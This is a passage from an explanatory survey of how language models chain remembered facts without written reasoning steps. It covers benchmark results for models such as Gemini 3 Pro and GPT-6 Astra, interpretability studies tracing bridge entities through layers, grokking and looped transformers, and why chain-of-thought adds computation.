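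They also acknowledge that the training data may have done too little to encourage two-hop reasoning. Each bridge entity appeared in two single facts and at most one two-hop fact, and earlier work on small transformers had found that the ratio of two-hop to single facts matters.

### Natural facts linked by numbers

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a test that links real facts in ways that ordinary text would not. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, which few texts about Tesla would mention.

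Most of the questions start from a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an atomic number, an age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. That number is then used to identify something else, such as an element, the winner of an award in a certain year or a US state by the order in which it joined the Union. Longer questions then ask for the state's motto or the winner's birthday.

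To guard against shortcuts, Greenblatt chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. He also left out phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as just another name for Andrew Johnson.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models had to reply with the answer alone.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
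|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. GPT-4's score on three hops, and perhaps Claude's, is also low enough to come mostly from guessing. Claude Opus 4 outperformed the newer Claude Opus 4.5.

These percentages include questions on which a model may lack a fact, so subtracting them from 100% does not give the compositionality gap. Greenblatt checked whether Claude Opus 4.5 knew the facts, and it correctly answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions, as well as 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. An older model such as GPT-4 may know fewer of the facts, which would explain part of its low score.

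### Tokens with no content

The scores for Claude and Gemini come from prompts in which the question is followed by a list of the numbers from 1 to 300. Without the list, Claude Opus 4 scored 17% on two hops and 5% on three, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Adding it nearly doubled Claude's score on two hops and Gemini's on three.

The numbers are the same for every question, so they contain no information about the answer, and the model does not write them itself. But the extra tokens give the transformer more positions at which to process the question before it answers, and the computation at later tokens can use results from earlier ones. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

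This is still latent reasoning, because the model writes no intermediate result that it could read back. But it means a model's score depends on the prompt as well as the question. Prompts often contain a lot of text that could serve the same purpose.

### How far to trust the Gemini result

Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the start of the model's reply, so that it would continue with the answer. He counted a reply as wrong if the service returned any reasoning with it.

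The service might have failed to report some of Gemini's reasoning, which would make its scores too high. Greenblatt thought there was a bit under a 10% chance that this had inflated the scores by a lot. Gemini's near-chance score on four-hop questions supports his estimate, because it could presumably have solved them with unreported reasoning. So does the 20-token limit he set on its output, which left little room for such reasoning. On the other hand, the unusual set-up may have lowered Gemini's scores.

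The choice of facts also affected the scores. On a second set of two-hop questions, which used better-known facts, Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt suspects that Gemini is especially good at recalling award winners, which the second set didn't include.

### Adding remembered numbers, and looking them up

Some questions require a model to recall two facts but not to chain them. In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle with such questions by 2026 unless they could write out their steps. His example was adding uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 of Greenblatt's attempts.

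On a larger set of such sums, Gemini scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.7%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores dropped to 36.0% and 7.3%. A model can recall the two numbers in a sum at the same time, but it cannot look up the element until it has added them. The drop suggests that models have more trouble with steps that must follow one another than with recalling several facts at once.

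Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts it might need, such as a list of years and Nobel Prize winners, so it only had to find the right row in each table. With the question and tables repeated in the prompt, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Chaining is much easier for the model when it can read the facts than when it has to recall them. Detkov and colleagues found the same difference in open models.

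### GPT-6 Astra and longer chains

Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra handled longer chains than the models in Greenblatt's test. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and ran each one at least 20 times on both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens for either.

Four of the questions ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the namesake of a capital city's airport. The questions differ in how they identify the city, and each row of the table adds a step to the one above.

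| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By its name, Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with "Albert Einstein's birthplace" in place of "Ulm" | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops, even if some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol about two or three. He describes the test as informal. Fifty attempts at one question show how consistently a model answers it, not how well it would do on similar questions. The number of steps is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Astra was right every time on a question about a physicist whose first name begins like the name of a grain, even after Subramani replaced the grain with a longer description that added several steps.

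A more systematic test gives the same ranking for stated links. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes 43 sets of tasks that models must answer without reasoning first. On one of these, a lookup task, GPT-5.5 scored 63%, and in a later run GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, including on chains of ten hops. But Greenblatt's tables showed that lookup is the easier part of the problem, so this result is weak evidence of how well models chain remembered facts.

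Subramani thinks Astra may do better because it sends its internal state through some layers more than once, which would give it several chances to retrieve a fact. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka treats the reports about Astra's architecture as rumours, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

### Why some models chain facts and others do not

Balesni and colleagues' models scored at chance when chaining two new facts, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% with two familiar ones. Part of the difference is due to progress between models, since GPT-4 had also learned the facts in pre-training but scored only 9.7% on Greenblatt's questions. Allen-Zhu found the first signs of latent two-hop reasoning only in his largest models, and he expects that bigger models with more training data may do better.

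Where the model learned the facts also matters. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama scored at chance when both facts came from fine-tuning and about 20% when one came from pre-training. The model's size and age can't explain that difference. It fits the results on knowledge editing, where GPT-J could repeat an edited fact but seldom use it in a longer chain.

Easier questions probably don't explain Gemini's score. Greenblatt's questions mostly go through numbers and years, and the best models in the filtered 2025 test scored about 5% when the bridge was a year. GPT-4's result is close to that. Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% even without the extra tokens, so it seems to have improved on a type of question that earlier models could hardly answer.

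It is less clear whether a newer model could also combine two facts learned separately in fine-tuning. Greenblatt's and Subramani's questions don't test this, because they use only facts from pre-training. Fine-tuning a model as capable as Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra on Balesni and colleagues' invented couples and cities would show whether the failure comes from fine-tuning itself or from the limits of the models they tested.

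## Why does chaining without written steps fail, and when does it succeed?

A transformer can name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" in a single pass only if it identifies John Lennon early enough for the layers above to look up whom he married. Each layer has its own parameters, so a fact stored in the lower layers may not be available to the upper ones. Experiments on small transformers suggest this is the main reason chaining fails. Chaining succeeds when training also stores the second fact in the upper layers, or when the model can run the same layers again. The evidence from large pre-trained models is more mixed.

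### Following the bridge entity through the layers

Researchers use two main techniques to trace facts inside a network. The logit lens turns the numbers in an earlier layer into probabilities for words. Yang and colleagues used it to look for Stevie Wonder in Llama 2. Activation patching copies numbers from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Patching can test whether the model uses the information that the logit lens finds in a layer.

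In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced the bridge entity through six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, phrased as unfinished sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model, they removed the questions it could answer from a fragment like "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared the questions the model got right with those it got wrong despite recalling both facts separately.

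To read a layer, the researchers copied its numbers into a new prompt that contained short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model continued the pattern by describing whatever the copied numbers represented. If it described John Lennon, the model had identified him by that layer. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 32 layers.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
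|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity is readable at "Imagine" | 46% | 46% |
| Average layer where it first appears | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Final answer is readable at the last word | 74% | 40% |
| Average layer where it first appears | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The bridge entity appeared before the final answer, as expected if the model takes the hops in order. When the model got the question wrong, the bridge entity was readable just as often but about three layers later, which left fewer layers for the second hop. Biran and colleagues think such delays contribute to the failures. However, the delay was smaller in the other models, and in two of the six the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

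To test this idea, Biran and colleagues copied the numbers from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same word, then let the model continue, so that information about Lennon went through some of the lower layers a second time. This repaired between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the word. These figures are generous because the researchers counted an answer as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some repairs may be due to chance. The researchers had no way to pick the right pair in advance, and they recommend written steps to anyone who simply wants better answers.

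### Training far beyond memorisation

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, to control which facts a model saw together. Each fact had the form "Barack's wife is Michelle". The 2,000 entities had 20 relations each, which gave 40,000 single facts.

Training also included two-hop facts such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", which follows from the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Wang and colleagues built these from 38,000 of the single facts. The other 2,000, called isolated facts, appeared in training only as single facts and were not used to build any two-hop facts. In their main example, the training data contained 273,600 two-hop facts, about 38% of the roughly 722,000 that can be built from the 38,000 single facts.

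Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model that reproduced more than 99% of its training facts after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it had answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about the same single facts, so it had mostly memorised its training data. When they kept training for about 50 times as long, accuracy on the new questions rose to almost 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Accuracy on questions built from the isolated facts stayed at zero after 2 million steps.

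Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to see what had changed. In the finished model, the first five layers identify Michelle from "Barack" and "wife". The layers above combine Michelle with the second relation and look up her year of birth. Michelle was already readable in layer 5 when the model had only memorised its training data, but changing the activations there hardly affected the answer. Their influence grew during the long training that followed, as the model slowly learned to use the result of the first hop for the second.

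### Why memorisation gives way to a general method

A rough count of what each method must store can explain why a model still changes after it fits its training data. A network that memorises everything needs an entry for each single fact and each two-hop fact, while one that looks up facts in sequence needs the single facts in its lower layers and a second copy, in its upper layers, of those that serve as a second hop.

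| Method | Single facts | Second copies | Two-hop facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise everything | 40,000 | 0 | 273,600 | 313,600 |
| Look up two facts in sequence | 40,000 | at most 40,000 | 0 | at most 80,000 |

The model first learns to memorise. But training also includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, so over time it favours a solution that needs less storage. The storage count leaves out the parameters that carry out the lookup, which Wang and colleagues expect to matter little when there are many facts.

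Two of their experiments support this explanation. Grokking happened sooner with stronger weight decay, and also with more two-hop facts per single fact, which take more storage to memorise. With 18 two-hop facts for each of the 38,000 single facts, the model scored 96.7% on new questions before it had finished memorising. At that ratio, though, the training data contains about 95% of all possible two-hop facts, so few questions are new. Adding entities at a fixed ratio made no difference, which fits the explanation because both methods then need proportionally more storage.

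The same count predicts the failure on isolated facts. No training question uses these facts as a second hop, so the model saves storage by leaving them out of its upper layers. When a test question needs one as its second hop, the model fails because those layers don't contain it.

### Why comparisons transfer

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with comparisons, such as whether one person is younger than another. The model again had to recall two facts, and answered new questions only after very long training. But this time it also succeeded with facts that had never appeared in a training comparison.

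A model comparing two ages can look up each one independently. The lower layers retrieve both at once, and the upper layers compare them. A single copy of each fact in the lower layers is therefore enough, including for the isolated facts.

In a harder version, the training data omitted some people's ages and only compared them with people of known age. To compare the two people in a question, the model had to find others who connected them. A small transformer scored 99.3% after long training, and had worked out most of the missing ages. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were given the facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3%, while guessing would score 33.3%. Those two models date from 2023 and 2024, and the small transformer was trained only on this set of facts, but this is still a rare case in which a model reasoned better with facts in its parameters than other models did with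 facts in their input.

### The second fact needs practice as a second hop

In Wang and colleagues' failed test, both hops used isolated facts. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested each position separately. For example, the model eventually learns to chain the fact about Barack's wife with Michelle's year of birth if the first fact is isolated but other two-hop training questions have used Michelle's year of birth as their second hop. It never learns to chain them if Michelle's year of birth is the isolated fact.

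They then removed certain facts from the second position in all training questions but left them everywhere else. The model failed exactly the questions that needed those facts as a second hop, though it could still use them as a first hop. Facts that had appeared more often in the second position also became usable earlier. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not expect this kind of gap in a systematic reasoner.

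The first hop is easier because the single fact and the two-hop question begin with the same words. The model reads from left to right, so its internal activity after "Barack's wife" is identical in both cases, and learning the single fact also trains the first half of the chain. But the shared beginning is not enough by itself. When Ye and colleagues raised the share of isolated facts from a fifth to half or more, the model could not use those facts as a first hop either.

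Their work also suggests caution about the logit lens. For facts used in two-hop training, the lens could recover the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases when the model had only memorised its data and could not yet chain facts. Chaining emerged later, as the model's representations of an entity became similar across different questions. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model may be unable to use a bridge entity even when the lens can recover it.

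Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern and looked for its cause in the upper layers. When a model is asked only for Michelle's year of birth, the lower layers find the year and the upper layers just pass it on. Learning the single fact therefore doesn't train the upper layers to look it up. Consistent with this, a linear formula could predict the last layer's output from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for two-hop questions.

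Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence by further training only the upper layers of a trained model on the isolated facts. They fed these layers the numbers that represent an entity and a relation inside the network, instead of words. The extra training contained no two-hop questions, but accuracy rose substantially on the questions that the model had always failed. The model had therefore failed because the second fact was not in a form that its upper layers could use, rather than because it lacked practice in chaining.

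### Two-hop practice in ordinary sentences

The experiments above used one invented token for each entity, whereas Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) used sentences in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as each person's birthday, university, employer, one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups, and each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group. The pre-training text contained single facts about both groups, but only one group also had two-hop statements, such as when a person's friend was born.

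They pre-trained small GPT-2 models on this text, then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the first group. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the remaining quarter and for the second group.

| Two-hop statements about the first group | First group, one hop | First group, two hops | Second group, one hop | Second group, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
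| Sentences that name the friend | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Sentences that omit the friend's name | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as database entries | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |

The best model answered 82% of the one-hop questions about the second group but only 1% of the two-hop questions. Practice with some people had not taught it a method it could apply to others. A model with a Llama-style architecture showed the same pattern. Without two-hop statements, a model with 774 million parameters did no better than one with 124 million.

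The 76% is harder to interpret because the pre-training text already contained two-hop statements about these people, so the model may have stored some of the answers directly. Karmim and colleagues suspect that it learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable method. All the models stayed at about 1–2% on three-hop questions.

Statements that named the friend did not help on their own, even though they spelled out both facts. The test questions leave out the friend's name, so the model has to produce it internally, and these statements don't give it practice at that. Ordinary text that spells out every link may be equally unhelpful, but Karmim and colleagues tested only synthetic biographies with two types of relationship.

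The need for second-hop practice could also explain why Balesni and colleagues' Llama model sometimes linked a new fact to an old one, but could not link two new facts it had learned separately. Pre-training could have given the model practice in using the old fact as a second hop. In the failed test, the second fact was new, and the model had never used it that way.

### What each extra hop costs

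Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training data longer chains require. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on facts about invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". Questions took the form "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The larger of their two datasets had 500 people and 20 relations, with questions about 100 of the people. The table shows the smallest training sets they tried that gave accuracy above 80%.

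| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of possible questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

With half as many questions, accuracy was only 4.9% for three hops and 6.3% for four. The number of questions needed grew about tenfold with each hop, but this estimate is rough because Yao and colleagues tried only certain numbers of questions, and none below 20,000 for two hops. Larger GPT-2 models, with up to about 770 million parameters, needed similar amounts of data on the smaller dataset.

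The growth comes from the number of possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 training questions were enough for four-hop questions. The model still had to chain four facts, but there were only 40,000 possible questions, as in the two-hop task.

Longer chains also need more layers. In the model that had learned four hops, patching showed that it used the person found by the first hop mainly in layer 1, the person found by the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and people found by later hops in higher layers. Yao and colleagues then trained shallower models on their smaller dataset, with enough questions for a 12-layer model to succeed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

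| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

An accuracy above 90% took three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops.

A theorem in the same paper explains why the required depth can grow in proportion to the chain's length. In these questions, the relations come before the person's name. A model that reads from left to right cannot use the name while it processes the relations, so it has to find the answer at the last few tokens, which receive information about the relations only through attention.

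Suppose the model has *L* layers with *H* attention heads each, and each head passes on a list of *d* numbers with *p* bits per number. Four tokens remain from the name onwards, so they can receive at most 4*LHpd* bits about the relations. Yao and colleagues then construct two relations that one can combine in at least (3/2)ᵏ ways over *k* hops, each of which links people to answers differently. Telling these apart takes more than *k*/2 bits. The model can therefore answer every question only if

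*L* ≥ *k*/(8*pdH*)

The proof assumes that where the model attends does not depend on the person's name. Yao and colleagues see no obvious way such dependence would help, but they could not rule it out.

The limit is also very loose. For the smallest GPT-2, with lists of 768 numbers, 12 heads and 16 bits per number, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would allow a single layer to handle a chain of a million hops. The limit proves that no fixed depth is enough for chains of every length, but the evidence that each additional hop takes about one more layer comes from the experiments.

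Training on easier questions first considerably reduces the amount of data needed. Yao and colleagues first trained a model on two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions. The model learned the four-hop task from 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million, or 232,000 questions in total including the easier ones. The number of questions needed still rose with each hop, but much more slowly. Mixing the same kinds of question from the start helped little. Training in stages lets the model build a lookup for the first hop in its lowest layers and then add later hops above it.

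### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs through the same block of layers several times before it answers. Every pass uses the same parameters, so the network can use one stored copy of a fact for either hop. The first pass can find Michelle and the next can look up her year of birth. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing parameters between the lower and upper halves of their model helped it chain isolated facts.

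*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this more thoroughly on data of the same design, again with 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts. A model with a four-layer block failed to chain the isolated facts when it ran the block once, but learned to do so when it ran the block twice or more. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes through the block, never succeeded.

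This takes a lot of training. A model with four passes memorised its data after about 100 rounds of training. It then learned to answer new questions about familiar combinations of facts, but could chain isolated facts only after thousands more rounds. Models with more passes learn faster. With four passes, the model reached its best results on the isolated facts after about 2,000 rounds, compared with 7,000 with two.

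Zhang and colleagues also trained looped models on invented facts and sentences based on Wikidata. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when isolated facts appeared in different positions.

| Model and data | First hop isolated | Second hop isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 98 | 79 | 66 |
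| Llama-style, Wikidata | 98 | 74 | 62 |

The ordinary transformer stayed near chance in the last two columns. The looped models did far better but still often failed when both facts were isolated.

Zhang and colleagues also compared a model's representation of a bridge entity it had inferred with its representation of the same entity when named in the input. The similarity was about 0 in the ordinary transformer and 0.81 in the looped one, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Balesni and colleagues had proposed that the mismatch seen in the ordinary transformer was why Llama could not chain two new facts.

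Looped models can also handle much longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained them on a smaller set of 2,000 single facts, starting with two hops and adding another whenever accuracy reached 95%. A model that ran its block eight times learned chains of up to 16 hops, and it solved chains of up to 24 when it could run the block more times during the test. The shortest chains took most of the training steps. One model needed more than 1.3 million steps to master four hops, but then reached 19 hops with few additional steps.

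Kohli and colleagues used only 15,000 training questions for each number of hops. With 10 relations and 200 entities, this is a tiny share of the possible questions for long chains. They did not see the tenfold growth that Yao and colleagues observed. The comparison is imperfect because they used a different dataset and combined looping with a gradual increase in difficulty, which also reduced the data that an ordinary transformer needed.

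After a certain number of passes, more passes weaken the model's preference for the right answer, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. Longer chains are more vulnerable because the model is less confident in their answers to begin with. Varying the number of passes during training slowed the decline. It also helped to end the loop only when the prediction had stopped changing and the model was confident in it.

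These results are consistent with Subramani's suggestion about why GPT-6 Astra handles longer chains than earlier models. But the looped models in these experiments were all small and learned little besides the task.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

Evidence that each hop takes place in a higher layer than the last comes mostly from two-hop questions and artificial data. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions of two to four hops from MQuAKE, the dataset that Zhong and colleagues built to test edited facts. They read the layers of GPT-J and Llama 3 with the same method as Biran and colleagues. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable in Llama 3, for questions the model answered correctly.

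| Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject's name | Final answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears before the final answer. On four-hop questions, the final answer appears before any of the three bridge entities, which could not happen if the model worked strictly hop by hop.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower layers recall many related facts at once, including some from later hops, and that attention in the upper layers selects among them. Their patching experiments suggest that this early recall, which they compare to intuition, influences the answer, and more strongly in weaker models and on longer questions.

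MQuAKE asks about real people and places, so early recall may come from association, the same kind of shortcut as in the Olympics question about Scarlett Johansson. The invented facts in the experiments on small transformers leave less room for such associations, which may be why the hops appear in a clearer order there. The evidence from Liu and colleagues therefore suggests that pre-trained models answer some long questions in another way, but it does not show that the layer-order account is wrong about chaining.

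Facts from deeper hops are also hard to read reliably in the lowest layers. When Liu and colleagues checked their results with several filters, the inversion on four-hop questions remained in Llama 3. The results for GPT-J are less certain because the model answered only 42 of the four-hop questions correctly.

### What grokking leaves unlearned

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that share parameters between layers. Their model needed about a million training steps to learn to chain 2,000 isolated facts. When they added training questions that used these facts as both first and second hops, the model succeeded within 300,000 steps and found the bridge entity in the same way. They conclude that grokking extends a procedure the model already applies to other facts, so almost perfect accuracy after long training does not necessarily show that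 the model has learned a general rule. Enough two-hop examples can produce the same result in fewer steps.

Accuracy can also rise without that procedure. When He and colleagues added practice only for the second hop, the model showed the typical delayed improvement, but it often gave the right answer without a readable bridge entity in its middle layers. Ye and colleagues showed that a readable entity may go unused, so the logit lens alone cannot show how the model reached its answer. But the model He and colleagues trained also failed a later test that required combining new facts with old ones.

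For that test, He and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 2,000 new single facts, together with some of the old facts and two-hop questions. Models that had learned to go through the bridge entity could use a new fact as the first hop almost at once, but not as the second hop, even though they identified the bridge entity correctly. Learning to use new facts as the second hop required either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

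Shared parameters should have let the model use the new facts in either hop, as it did with the isolated facts that Kohli and colleagues included from the beginning. Those earlier facts stayed in the training data for thousands of rounds, whereas the new facts were added in a later round of fine-tuning. Looping seems to allow a model to reuse a fact in the second hop, but the model still has to learn to do so.

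Suppose developers correct such a model by fine-tuning it on a new address for Yoko Ono. If the results of He and colleagues carry over from invented facts to real ones, the model could give the new address when asked where Yoko Ono lived, but not when asked where John Lennon's spouse lived.

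## How much does writing out the steps help?

Writing out the steps helps most when a model has the facts but must use them in sequence. Balesni and colleagues taught models two new facts. The models could not combine them when answering immediately, but they got most of the answers right when they wrote out the steps. Written steps also help a model recall single facts. They do not correct a wrong fact at the start of a chain, and models still make more mistakes as chains grow longer.

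### Why a written step adds computation

Once a model has written "The singer of Imagine is John Lennon", Lennon's name is in the input to its next forward pass, so the model can use every layer to find his spouse, not just the upper ones.

Fixed depth also limits what a transformer can compute in general. Without written steps, it resembles a circuit that gets wider as the input gets longer but never deeper. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside this class.

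*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer's gain from writing intermediate tokens depends on how the number of those tokens grows with the input length, *n*.

| Intermediate tokens | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log *n* | About 10 | Slightly more at best |
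| In proportion to *n* | About 1,000 | Everything that a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly more |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states, like a turnstile that is either locked or open. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

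For the proof, Merrill and Sabharwal had a transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token records one move of the machine, so a calculation of 500 moves takes 500 tokens. To make the next move, the transformer uses attention to add up the earlier movements and find the current position on the tape, then retrieves the last symbol written there.

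The last row of the table includes drawing conclusions from rules like those in SimpleLogic. The 12-layer BERT whose parameters researchers set by hand for those puzzles could handle ten steps. A transformer that writes down each conclusion can reuse the same layers for the next one.

These results rest on widely believed but unproven assumptions about complexity classes. They also show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. The theory concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it does not explain why a model fails to name Lennon's spouse. That question takes only two hops, few enough for a single pass, and the experiments on where networks store facts explain the failure better.

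### Taking the steps away

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory by erasing steps that a model had already written. In the main task, an object can be in any of 60 orientations, and the model has to name its orientation after a series of rotations. According to the theory, a transformer that answers immediately can do no better than guess once the series is long enough.

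Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even after 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these steps with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models that wrote fewer steps than there were rotations also did no better than guessing. Without any steps, a model could keep track of about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

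Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model, did the same task in words. With its full reasoning, it was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight, but it never scored above 3% when filler replaced the reasoning. Filler gives a transformer more positions to compute at, like the list of numbers that helped the models in Greenblatt's test, but it does not let one result feed into the next pass.

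Erasing the reasoning lowered four open models' scores on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points. Four ways of erasing the steps gave scores within 11 points of one another, which suggests that the drop was not just due to an unfamiliar block of filler. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its reasoning on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, it solved 33.3% of them. The correct answer already appeared in 38.3% of those halves. In the last pass, a model seems mostly to read off an answer that the steps have already produced.

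### Using a stored fact, and searching backwards

Writing out the steps can matter even when a question requires recalling only one fact about each person. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023) trained small GPT-2-style models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models could then state almost everyone's birth date and university major.

The researchers fine-tuned these models on questions that use the facts, such as whether Anya was born in an even month. They also gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had the luckier major. They trained on questions about half the people and tested on the other half. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

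| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Who has the later birth month? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Who has the luckier major? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| By how much is it luckier? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

The model needed training on questions about 50,000 people to reach the good immediate score in the first row, although it only had to sort 12 months into odd and even. With 10,000 people, the score was 75.9%. For majors, immediate answers were barely better than guessing even after 2.5 million training examples. If the model first writes out the major, such as "Communications", it then only has to look up that major's score.

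Practice at writing out facts did not carry over to answering immediately. A model trained on both kinds of answer still compared majors correctly only 55.0% of the time when it had to answer without first writing them down. Wang and colleagues got a small transformer to compare remembered ages without written steps, but only by training it far beyond the point of memorisation. Allen-Zhu and Li may not have trained their models long enough to see this.

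The order of recall mattered too. When the biographies always gave a person's employer before the employer's city, the model could name the employer and then the city. It did much worse when it had to start with the city.

No prompt or training method made inverse search work. In this task, the model reads a person's details and has to name the person. Accuracy stayed near zero even when the question gave every detail, unless the biographies had put some details before the name. Writing out a step helps little here because the model is missing the name, which is the answer itself.

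GPT-4 could do one kind of inverse search, finding the Bible verse before a given one, by writing the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. This works because Bible texts online have numbers both before and after the verses. The sentences of *Pride and Prejudice* have no numbers, and GPT-4 could give the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time.

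Calderon and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5, answering immediately, recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the original order and 74% when it was reversed. When the model reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, the 13 models recognised the answers to reversed questions at least about as well as the answers to questions in the original order. A model could therefore propose several names and check each against facts it recalls in the original order, although the researchers did not test whether GPT-5 does this. Facts from Wikipedia, unlike those in the invented biographies, may also appear in both orders in a model's training text.

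### How steps help a model remember

Calderon and colleagues asked about single facts, which don't require a chain of steps. Reasoning still let models trained for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. The models were therefore mostly retrieving facts rather than working them out.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons for this. First, extra tokens help even if they have no content. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Repeating the phrase beyond about 2,000 tokens made the answers worse, and no amount of repetition matched real reasoning. Filler was useless for rotations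 but could help here because recalling one fact does not require a series of results that build on one another.

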